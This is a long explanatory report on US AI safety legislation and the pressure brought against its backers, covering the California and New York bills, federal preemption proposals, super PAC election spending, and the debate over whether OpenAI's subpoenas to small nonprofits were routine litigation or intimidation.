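# Pressure on AI safety legislators and nonprofits: subpoenas, lobbying, campaign money and the limits of acceptable influence

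## The bills, the companies and the means of pressure

AI safety bills would require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent or report severe harm from those models. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Several US states have considered such bills since 2024. Developers and their investors have responded with lobbying, campaign money and, in OpenAI's case, subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised the company.

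Some observers regard this as ordinary litigation and politics, open to any industry that faces new rules. Others call it intimidation. Still others object to company money on both sides, including the millions Anthropic has given to a group that supports safety bills. They fear regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

### Three state bills

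California's SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was the strictest of the bills at the centre of the dispute. The version passed in August 2024, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general. For a violation that caused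 injury or property damage, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly to its size test. He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller specialised models might turn out just as dangerous. He also wrote that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or did basic tasks. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The Los Angeles Times reported the veto under the headline *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom did not give the industry's opposition as a reason, though he opened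 his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. A California Assembly committee analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". The bill has no shutdown requirement, no compulsory audit and no ban on releasing a risky model. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and leave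 safety staff free to report dangers to the authorities. The company writes its own framework, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company breaks it. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out closer to SB 1047 and ended up closer to SB 53. Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it, and both houses passed it in June 2025. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* described that version as barring developers from releasing any model they judged to carry an unreasonable risk of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's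 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and signed it on 19 December 2025 only after the legislature had agreed to change it. The changes removed the release ban and replaced the test of computing power with a revenue test identical to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so that a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and a repeat violation at most $3 million. The replacement text, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, is still tougher than California's law in places. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also help pay the running costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services and file a statement with it that, if the company is privately held, names everyone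 who owns 5 percent or more. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

It is hard to tell how much of this softening the companies caused. The sponsors' press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), presented the signing as a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". According to Newsday (2026), the industry-backed campaign network Leading the Future opposed the original bill and went along with the modified one. That sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but also with the governor simply having thought the bill was badly drafted.

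### One federal standard

Congress can preempt state laws of this kind. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. SB 53 includes a clause acknowledging that federal law can preempt it.

Large technology firms want Congress to preempt state AI laws. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the usual argument at a discussion covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). She said a "patchwork" of state rules could disrupt innovation at a critical moment and damage American competitiveness. The argument has some merit, because a developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere. Fifty sets of rules would all apply to the same product, and the strictest state would in effect legislate for the others. On frontier safety, though,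 there is little of a patchwork so far. New York rewrote its law to match California's definitions, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in both states. The complaint is stronger for the many state laws on other matters, such as algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance and deepfakes.

Critics of preemption worry that a national rule would replace stronger state protections with weaker ones. That depends on what Congress enacts, and the proposals have differed a great deal. The first was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a third proposal, a 269-page draft that would bar state laws on the development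 of AI models for three years. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the draft would also require large developers to undergo independent audits every six months, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act does.

A preemptive law can also set a floor instead of a ceiling. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that Trahan was reworking another bill by the same pair, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. States could still pass stricter rules under a floor, so it would do little for a company whose main complaint is that state laws differ.

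The authority to preempt state laws lies with Congress, but President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws by executive order. His order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the order also directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous.

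Delay in Congress hurts the companies. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, said at the same discussion as Huddleston that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing laws that differ. This partly explains why a state bill in New York or California attracts national money.

### The companies, their critics and the legislators

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, and its plan to restructure as a for-profit company needed the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs the rival developer xAI, has sued OpenAI. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and trains its own AI models. Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests heavily in technology companies. Anthropic makes the chatbot Claude and competes with OpenAI.

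Two campaign networks account for most of the election money discussed here. Leading the Future, formed in 2025, favours light regulation and says Congress should take the lead. Its donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. By the New York primary in June 2026, it had spent roughly $24 million on the election cycle and reportedly had $50 million left, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Public First, run by the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson of Oklahoma, supports regulation and exists to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave it $20 million. Carson told the Associated Press that it had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations.

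Wiener wrote both California bills. Bores, a former computer engineer, worked for Palantir and says he left over its immigration enforcement work. He ran for Congress in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary, a race on which both networks spent millions.

Seven nonprofits recur in the dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas, and they are a mixed group:

- Encode campaigns for AI legislation, and a bill analysis, California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists it among the three organisations behind SB 53.
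- The Midas Project is a watchdog group that Tyler Johnston founded; it raised concerns about OpenAI's restructuring in an open letter.
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) does legal work on the dangers of new technologies.
- Future of Life Institute works on large-scale risks from technology and is best known for its 2023 open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models.
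- Ekō runs international campaigns against corporate misconduct.
- San Francisco Foundation is a community foundation that makes grants in the Bay Area.
- Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity opposed OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control.

### The means of pressure

The mildest way to oppose a bill is through testimony and letters. Speaking at a hearing or writing to a legislator or governor, a company explains under its own name what is wrong with the text and tries to persuade the person with the vote or the veto by argument. OpenAI wrote such a letter to Newsom about SB 53. The nearest equivalent in court is the amicus brief, which an outsider files to inform the judge without becoming a party to the case.

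Paid lobbyists make the same arguments to legislators and their staff in private, often over months. Under disclosure rules, the public can usually learn who paid a lobbyist and how much, but far less about what the lobbyist said.

Advertising puts pressure on legislators through voters. Much of it can come from 501(c)(4) groups, nonprofits that may lobby and run political advertisements, usually without naming their donors. A voter who sees an advertisement against a bill may therefore have no way to learn which company paid for it.

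Election spending threatens a legislator's seat. It usually comes from a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The spending affects the targeted candidate first, but Bores has argued that it is also meant to pressure other legislators, and that they will drop their own bills. If they do, that is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or legislation for fear of the consequences.

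A subpoena differs from all of these because a court can enforce it. Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit when each side can demand evidence before trial, and a third-party subpoena extends that demand to someone outside the case. The recipient can comply, negotiate or ask a judge to narrow or cancel the demand, but cannot simply ignore it, and each option takes time or money. A subpoena's official purpose is to gather evidence, not to apply pressure. OpenAI says that its subpoenas to Encode and The Midas Project served its defence against Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the recipients suspect OpenAI meant to intimidate them or overwhelm them with paperwork.

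The far end of the scale is a lawsuit against the critic, who then faces years of legal fees and possibly damages. Lawyers call such a suit a SLAPP (strategic lawsuit against public participation) when its purpose is to burden the critic rather than to win. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, stressed that the company had not sued Encode or its lawyer, Nathan Calvin.

This ranking is by legal compulsion, and a ranking by actual harm could be different. A multimillion-dollar advertising campaign may help end a political career, while a narrow subpoena may take its recipient an afternoon to answer.

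### Timeline

- 28–29 August 2024: The California Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 12 June 2025: Both houses of the New York legislature pass the RAISE Act.
- June 2025: California's working group on frontier models publishes its final report.
- July 2025: The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
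- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- 13 September 2025: The California Senate gives SB 53 its final approval, 29–8.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- October 2025: Encode and The Midas Project make OpenAI's subpoenas public.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws.
- 19 December 2025: Hochul signs the RAISE Act on the understanding that the legislature will amend it.
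- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the RAISE Act amendments.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan release a draft federal bill with three years of preemption.
- 23 June 2026: Bores loses the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.
- November 2026: Politico reports that Trahan is redrafting the FRONTIER Act to preempt only weaker state laws.

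## The view that this is normal litigation and normal politics

People who hold this view say that companies in lawsuits routinely demand evidence from anyone who may have it, and that industries facing new rules routinely spend money to elect candidates who prefer lighter ones. The fullest statements of the view come from people with a stake in the dispute: OpenAI's Jason Kwon on the subpoenas, and the strategists of Leading the Future on the election spending.

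### OpenAI's defence of its subpoenas

Kwon posted two statements in October 2025, after Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, and The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, had described their subpoenas on social media. When Fortune (2025) asked OpenAI for comment, the company pointed to the first statement. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reprinted both statements, along with the nine document requests to Encode, and attacked them line by line.

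Kwon began by saying that Elon Musk was suing to damage OpenAI for his own financial benefit. Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in Musk's support, and it had not fully disclosed its funding. Kwon thought it strange that a safety organisation would side with Musk. OpenAI therefore wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming the company. In his second statement, Kwon extended the suspicion to other groups, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

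The suspicion had some basis. Musk runs a rival developer and had bid for OpenAI in February 2025. He had reportedly tried to involve Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the bid, which helps explain why the requests mention Meta. A competitor who wanted to stop the restructuring would have had an obvious reason to pay charities to object to it. OpenAI had also filed counterclaims accusing Musk of harassment. Michael Page, a former litigator and former OpenAI employee who criticised the subpoenas at length, accepts that the counterclaims entitled OpenAI to relevant evidence from outsiders, provided that its requests were narrow and well founded. OpenAI was still accusing Musk in April 2026, when Kwon asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into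 Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

But a rival's hostility to OpenAI is not evidence about Encode, and Kwon's argument needs some reason to think that Musk or another competitor was backing these particular groups. Page points out that Encode's amicus brief included information about its funding, and that LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō filed no amicus brief in the case. All of them had publicly criticised Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher, said that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring, so a safety group needed no hidden sponsor to oppose it. Calvin says that Encode has never taken money from Musk or spoken to him. Evidence of a payment or a coordinated plan would have largely vindicated Kwon, but he offered none. He wrote that discovery had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered.

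Kwon also argued that a subpoena is not an accusation. He called it a routine step that carries no penalty, and said that a group without relevant documents could simply say so. Calvin had described a sheriff's deputy arriving at his home during dinner. Kwon answered that OpenAI's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often serve legal papers part-time, and that the process server had called first to arrange a time. Some outsiders also thought the reaction was overdone. The AI researcher Richard Ngo called the phrase "scorched earth" extremely hyperbolic. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, thought OpenAI had overreached but thanked it for using the courts "like a civilized institution".

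Companies often subpoena outsiders, but Kwon's argument depends on a narrower claim, that they often subpoena nonprofits about their funding and lobbying because the nonprofits filed an amicus brief or campaigned on the same side as an opponent. Page calls this highly unusual, and the journalist Timothy Lee said that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. These are two people's impressions, though both are well placed to judge. Several comparable subpoenas from other companies would be strong evidence against their view, but Kwon cited none.

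The request that drew the most anger asked Encode for all documents about SB 53. Kwon replied that "all" is standard language, and that lawyers on each side then narrow the request through objections and negotiation. Lawyers have a sound reason to draft this way, since if they ask for too little they may never learn about documents just outside the request. But the defence works only if the narrowing happens. Calvin says that Encode objected to handing over its private communications and that OpenAI never replied. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers did talk, and civilly. If Calvin is right, OpenAI may have quietly dropped the demand, which would be consistent with its being a starting point for negotiation. Encode still had to get legal advice on the demand as written.

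Finally, Kwon denied that OpenAI had a motive to harass the bill's supporters. He wrote that the company "did not oppose" SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonising it with other standards. He added that OpenAI had been among the first to sign the European Union's code of practice for AI, that it lets government institutes in the United States and Britain test its models, and that its staff had been free to support SB 1047. Calvin disputes this account of OpenAI's position on SB 53, citing the company's letter to Governor Newsom. Kwon made a stronger point when he noted that Johnston's subpoena does not mention the bill. But the restructuring gave OpenAI another possible motive, because every group on Page's list had campaigned against it and two attorneys general were still deciding whether to approve it.

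### Leading the Future's defence of its spending

The two men who run Leading the Future come from conventional campaign politics. Zac Moffatt founded a Republican consulting firm and advised Mitt Romney's presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, and is also the spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. In their launch announcement, published in Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), they promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States, along with "those who support that agenda". They presented the network as a counterweight to what Fortune (2025) quotes them calling "a vast force" that wants to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation".

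The a16z-backed super PAC named Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025 and said why. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, it called the RAISE Act one of the "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would slow the country and let China win. This openness counts in favour of the normal-politics view. Voters could learn who was attacking Bores and why, and the first advertisement, in December, was about the bill. According to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), Bores said that he appreciated how straightforward the group was being and that he simply forwarded the threat to his constituents.

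The second advertisement, which had nothing to do with AI safety, said that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter calling this false, but Vlasto refused to back down. "Given his rhetoric, the public is entitled to full transparency," he said in City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026), and called on Bores to disclose what he had worked on, for which clients and for how much money.

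This principle is hard to fault, since candidates can expect opponents to examine their careers, but it defends the advertisement only if the advertisement was accurate. City & State had found that Bores's years at Palantir overlapped with the company's ICE contract. That does not show that he worked on the contract, and Bores says he never did. Vlasto has also explained the choice of subject more bluntly, saying that ICE would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that the group runs whatever campaign is "most effective". Campaign consultants in both parties would say the same, but that argument is about winning elections rather than informing voters.

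The case against a patchwork of state laws is more serious. Jesse Hunt, a strategist working with the network, told CNN that the leading US AI industry could "flatline" if policymakers gave in to "fringe ideology" (Wright, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*). Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's advocacy arm, claimed there was "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach, and Newsio (2025) reports that his group planned 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in a single week. On this view, the spending serves a national interest that happens to coincide with the donors' own. In April 2026, Moffatt and Vlasto said they judged candidates by their commitment to a national framework that creates jobs and protects users, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

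This would justify the campaign against Bores only if state safety laws differed enough to slow developers down. Leading the Future's later positions make that claim harder to defend. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Vlasto denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed to its support for the RAISE Act as signed. Moffatt has said that "states play a critical role in getting this right", and the group has endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

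These statements are consistent if the network objects only to state laws that differ from one another. But Hochul had already brought New York's law close to California's when she signed it in December 2025. Leading the Future had spent about $1.3 million against Bores by mid-February and about $8 million in all, so it spent most of the money after the two laws had largely converged. A defender can reply that Bores was running for Congress, where he might have pushed for his original, stricter bill as the national standard. That reply is less convincing because the winner, Micah Lasher, also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes.

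Campaigns of this kind also have a precedent. CNBC describes the AI groups as following the example of Fairshake, which spent $200 million on the 2024 elections on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry. Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, digital currencies pegged to assets such as the dollar. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending in the 2026 midterms at $54 million or more, which is modest by comparison. The precedent shows that the practice is common, but whether it is acceptable depends on one's view of Fairshake.

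### The right to petition

The First Amendment protects "the right of the people … to petition the Government for a redress of grievances". In practice this right covers companies as well as individuals, even when their motives are selfish. The leading case is *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). A group of railroads had hired a public relations firm to turn the public and legislators against long-distance trucking, partly through organisations that looked independent. The campaign helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The truckers sued under antitrust law and lost. The Supreme Court held that the law did not apply to a genuine attempt to influence legislation, even if the railroads' only purpose was to destroy their competitors.

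A frontier developer that asks a governor to veto a safety bill is doing much the same thing as the railroads did, but more openly. Election advertising is separately protected as speech. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court held that the government may not ban corporations from spending independently on elections. The rights-based argument against banning the lobbying or the advertisements is therefore very strong.

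The right to petition is a much weaker defence of the subpoenas. In 1972 the Supreme Court extended the *Noerr* principle to lawsuits, except sham ones, so OpenAI can claim some protection for what it does in court. But a subpoena uses a court's authority to make a private party hand something over, and in *Theofel v. Farey-Jones* (2004) a federal appeals court doubted that such a demand resembles petitioning the government at all. The groups OpenAI subpoenaed had themselves been petitioning, by lobbying legislators and writing to attorneys general, so someone who values that right has to count any burden on them as a harm.

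The argument also depends on the assumption that a company's conduct is acceptable if the company has a legal right to it. A constitutional right limits what the government may do to a company, but nobody has to approve of how the company uses that right.

### Lobbying as a supply of expertise

Richard Hall, a political scientist, and Alan Deardorff, an economist, offered a more favourable account of lobbying in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). Older theories treated lobbying as a way to buy votes or change legislators' minds. Neither explains why lobbyists spend so much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators care about more issues than they have time for. Suppose a state senator wants progress on both housing and AI, and must divide her time between them. A lobbyist who explains the technical literature, drafts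 amendments and counts votes on the AI bill relaxes what economists would call her budget constraint, in this case on time. She can get more done on AI in the same hours, without having changed her mind about anything.

AI safety bills fit this theory well, because developers know things about training and testing models that few legislative offices could find out alone. Even Bores, a computer scientist by training, took drafts of the RAISE Act to industry contacts. Over many rounds of revision, he dropped some of the requirements the industry most disliked, including third-party audits.

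The same episode shows a weakness in the argument, because a legislator who needs technical advice is badly placed to tell whether a suggested revision makes a rule workable or just painless for those it regulates. The argument also depends on the information being true, and Andrew Gounardes, Bores's co-sponsor, says that technology lobbyists "will lie through their teeth" to avoid regulation. In Hall and Deardorff's model, groups subsidise their allies, so the side that can pay for more lobbyists gives its allies more help. Legislators end up better informed overall only if other interests can afford to do the same.

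The theory also doesn't cover everything developers and their investors have done, because it describes only help for friendly legislators. Spending $8 million to defeat an unfriendly legislator does not provide expertise, and neither does a subpoena.

### Organised opponents

Defenders of the industry also deny that rich companies are overwhelming a few volunteers. Bores had wealthy backers too. He lost the New York primary even though Public First spent $15 million on his behalf, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. On those numbers, the primary looks like a contest between two well-funded campaigns. Public First's total for the midterms, which NDTV Profit puts at more than $63 million, is also larger than Leading the Future's.

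This is a good answer to the claim that safety advocates had no means of fighting back in the election. It is a poor answer to complaints about the subpoenas, because safety groups have separate budgets. Encode had three full-time employees when OpenAI demanded its documents. Public First did not launch until November 2025, after OpenAI had served the subpoenas, and a super PAC's advertising budget does not pay a small charity's legal bills. Public First's best-known donor is Anthropic, so its funding shows that one frontier developer can oppose others, but not that the industry's critics could match the industry's spending without such a donor.

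## The view that it is intimidation

People can call OpenAI's subpoenas intimidation and still accept that the company had a real lawsuit to defend. Nathan Calvin of Encode accuses OpenAI of using that lawsuit as a "pretext" to frighten critics who had their own reasons for opposing the company. Others make the weaker claim that the way OpenAI defended itself was bound to frighten small organisations, whether or not anyone intended that.

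### The argument in steps

One argument that the subpoenas were intimidation is that the recipients were tiny compared with OpenAI, which was worth about $500 billion. The Midas Project's only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston, who told Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, that it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. A large company has staff lawyers who routinely handle subpoenas, but Johnston had to find a lawyer before he could learn how much of the demand he could refuse. Encode's Sunny Gandhi told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, "It's terrifying to have a half a trillion dollar company come after you."

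The subpoena also burdens its recipient, even if OpenAI never gets a document. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that a group that complies must search its records at length and write detailed answers, and that one that asks a judge to cancel the subpoena will spend just as much fighting OpenAI. This leaves out a cheaper option, which is to send a written objection and wait to see whether OpenAI goes to court. Encode did that, and as far as Calvin knows nothing further happened, but even a group that objects needs legal advice first.

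The Midas Project based *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, partly on private conversations with former employees. OpenAI's demand covered those conversations. Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI had asked for, but a former employee who hears about the demand may still hesitate to talk to him.

Critics argue that OpenAI could have learned what it says it wanted to know with a much narrower request. Johnston says that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish" and moved on. The San Francisco Foundation says it told OpenAI's representatives at a meeting, months before it received its subpoena, that it had no financial or other relationship with Musk.

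OpenAI's defenders can fairly reply that a company that suspects hidden funding has no reason to take the suspect's word for it. But a subpoena can be limited to questions about funding. One of the requests to Encode asked only about direct or indirect funding from Musk, and even thezvi, who calls the affair "lawfare", found no fault with that request. OpenAI might also defend its request for a full list of donors, since Musk could have paid through an intermediary whom Encode did not recognise. It is much harder to see how a suspicion about Musk's money justifies asking for every document about a state bill. Calvin similarly wrote that if OpenAI had asked only about funders and contacts with Musk, "maybe you could argue it was in good faith."

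Encode and The Midas Project both kept criticising OpenAI, so if the subpoenas silenced anyone, it was probably other groups. Any small group thinking of campaigning against OpenAI can now see that it might be subpoenaed too. Johnston wrote that the tactic might have worked on him if he had been "a bit more green, or a bit more easily intimidated".

Critics thought the timing made this worse. Encode's subpoena arrived while the legislature was still debating SB 53, and Johnston's came shortly before two attorneys general were due to decide on the restructuring. A distraction would hurt the groups most in those weeks. But the Musk case was in discovery at the same time, so the timing also fits the innocent explanation.

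### Whether an amicus brief invites a subpoena

Kwon replied to Encode that a group that "inserts" itself into a lawsuit becomes subject to standard legal processes. Michael Page answers that Encode never became a party. A party has claims or money at stake and must open its files to the other side. Encode had given the judge an argument on one question, whether stopping the restructuring would serve the public interest, and a judge can assess that argument without reading Encode's email.

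Page added that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had filed an amicus brief in the same case, and joked that "her subpoena is forthcoming". Filing a brief was plainly not enough to attract a subpoena, so OpenAI's actual reason had to be its suspicion about who was behind Encode. Page says that nobody has a general legal right to know who funds their critics.

Encode could still be subpoenaed under Page's argument. Courts can compel outsiders to provide relevant evidence whether or not they have filed a brief, and Page accepts that OpenAI had some right to ask, but he shows that the brief added nothing to that right. He concluded that OpenAI was conducting "either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation", and that both make criticism expensive because critics have to pay lawyers. Page acknowledged that he was not a neutral observer, since he had worked with several of the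 subpoenaed groups on an open letter against the restructuring.

Grimmelmann is more sceptical than Page about the evidence OpenAI wanted. He found it "really hard" to see how Musk's funding of nonprofits would be relevant to the lawsuit, particularly when the suspected links were so speculative. He said Kwon's approach might be appropriate in litigation between "behemoths" such as OpenAI and Musk's company X, but called it "really oppressive" to treat nonprofits that way. He also compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's litigation against nonprofits that had criticised X.

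### Reactions from staff, researchers and commentators

Criticism also came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, then its head of mission alignment, wrote on X that "this doesn't seem great", and that saying so was possibly "a risk to my whole career". He agreed with Kwon that Musk was "certainly out to get us", but thought OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight him with. He commended Calvin for speaking up.

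Achiam compared the episode to OpenAI's nondisparagement crisis, when former employee Daniel Kokotajlo revealed that the company was threatening departing staff with the loss of their equity to keep them from criticising it. He concluded that OpenAI would lose the public's trust if it ever "even *seem*[ed]" to be targeting "the little guy". By that standard the subpoenas were a mistake even if every request had an honest purpose. He also wrote that dangerous uses of power come from many small, borderline choices that nobody resists, an explanation that doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions.

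Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but objected to "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about the subpoenas and said they should. Neel Nanda, a researcher at the rival developer Google DeepMind, said Kwon had not explained why OpenAI wanted an advocate's private messages about SB 53. He found this especially bad because the bill protects whistleblowers. He thought current and former OpenAI employees had probably talked to Encode in confidence and would not want the company to read what they had said.

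Toner had fallen out with Altman and Nanda works for a competitor, so neither is disinterested. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who is not an ally of the safety groups, is harder to discount. After reading the requests that Kwon had posted in OpenAI's defence, he said that they did not support Kwon's account. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond expects OpenAI to have exclusive access to fleets of AI lawyers soon, and argued that it should show restraint before lawsuits become contests of computing power. That would make Grimmelmann's point about cost more serious, because OpenAI could produce demands for almost nothing while a small charity would still have to pay people to answer them.

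These reactions are mostly social media posts, and thezvi and Calvin, who collected many of them, both opposed the subpoenas, so the reactions are weak evidence of how many people in the field agreed. None of the dissenters defended the requests in full.

Richard Ngo had a point when he objected to Timothy Lee's use of the phrase "scorched earth". A company determined to destroy its critics would have done more than OpenAI did after Encode refused. But even if the phrase was exaggerated, the subpoenas may still have been wrong.

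Andrew Critch was comparing the courts with the alternatives. A powerful AI company might investigate its critics in secret, perhaps using its own AI systems, and nobody could object. When it uses a court, a judge can examine its demands and the recipients can publish them, which is how these demands became public.

Lee offered a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and "didn't supervise them closely". He recalled a publication that once sent him a freelance contract that would have made him pay its legal bills if someone sued over his article. Its lawyers had apparently suggested the clause and nobody had pushed back. Lee did not think this would excuse OpenAI, since a client that hires a "bulldog lawyer" is responsible for the harm the lawyer does.

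### Intent, indifference and effect

The word "intimidation" can mean that OpenAI wanted to frighten its critics, that it did not care whether it frightened them, or that they were frightened. People often switch between these claims, although evidence for one may barely support another.

An internal message or the testimony of someone involved could establish what the people who approved the subpoenas were trying to achieve, but neither has become public, and the confidentiality of legal advice may keep it that way. Critics instead point to the breadth of the requests, their timing and the reputation of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane helped set up the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake and co-wrote a book on damage control that includes the commandment "Respond with Overwhelming Force", as Lapowsky recounts in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*.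 Calvin quoted someone who had worked on a campaign with Lehane and told the New Yorker that "the goal was intimidation".

This makes intent plausible, but a man's reputation is weak evidence about a particular legal document, and nobody has shown that Lehane was involved in the subpoenas. A friend of his told Lapowsky that he is ruthless in politics but not "a soulless fixer", and fights only for causes that match his values. The Tech Oversight Project, which published *The OpenAI Files* with The Midas Project and openly accused OpenAI of "lawfare", had reported no subpoena by late October 2025. That is weak evidence against intimidation, because the group would have been an obvious target if OpenAI was trying to frighten the people behind that report.

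Indifference is easier to establish, because it requires only that OpenAI knew, or could easily have known, what it was imposing on these groups and did little to reduce it. The Midas Project's income was in its tax filing. Grimmelmann suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. In August 2025, a judge in the Musk case said the court was reconsidering its permission for part of OpenAI's discovery, "having seen the scope" of what the company was seeking. The Future of Life Institute says it received a subpoena on 2 October that was also "quite broad".

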